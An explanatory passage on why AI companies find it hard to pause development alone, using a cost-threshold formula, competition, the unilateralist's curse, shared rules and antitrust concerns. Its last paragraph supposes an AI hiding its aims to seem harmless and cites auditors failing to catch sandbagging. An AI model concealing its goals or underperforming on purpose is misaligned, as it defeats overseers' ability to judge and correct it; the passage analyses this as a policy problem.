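A company might stop if the harm it expected to prevent was greater than the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is, *a* the share of that loss that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *a* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means that *p* has to exceed

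*C* / (*a* × *L*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI would cause a loss of 100 and that a company without rivals would lose 2 by stopping. Stopping would remove the whole danger, so *a* is 1, and the company should stop if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. If the company has rivals, customers leave during the pause, which raises its loss from stopping to 10. Somebody else may also build the same AI, so stopping prevents only a quarter of the expected loss. The company should now stop only if the chance of danger is above 40 per cent, so it needs much stronger evidence even though the AI is just as dangerous as before.

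The complaint that the industry could simply stop itself is therefore only partly fair. A company can always stop its own work, but according to a summary published by Fudan University, one report warns that a laboratory acting alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. That reasoning is also very convenient for a company that would prefer to continue anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

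Disagreement about the danger makes the problem worse. If five companies would each stop at a 40 per cent chance of danger, and their estimates range from 20 points below the average to 20 points above it, the least worried company won't stop until the average reaches 60 per cent. Until that company stops, the others gain less by stopping. Rendall and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone. Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously but disagree about whether to pause, so executives and politicians who are less worried will easily find an expert who supports carrying on.

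A shared rule would help with both problems. If the companies all had to stop together, each might lose 4 instead of 10, and stopping might prevent 80 per cent of the expected loss. Stopping would then be justified at a 5 per cent chance of danger, rather than 40 per cent. Cotra made a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, telling Axios that people would not escape "this trap" without agreed rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

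Companies cannot easily write such a rule by themselves. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Competition law may also treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, according to the Chinese-language version of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The measurements are not ready either, because laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways.

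A rule that required evidence of danger could still fail if an AI hid its aims. If the AI seemed harmless, officials might put the chance of danger at 1 per cent, which is too low to justify a pause even if everyone stopped together. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it would apply to any sufficiently capable model, however well it behaved. But investigators would have to work out during the wait whether the model was hiding anything, which the auditors in the sandbagging game could not do reliably.
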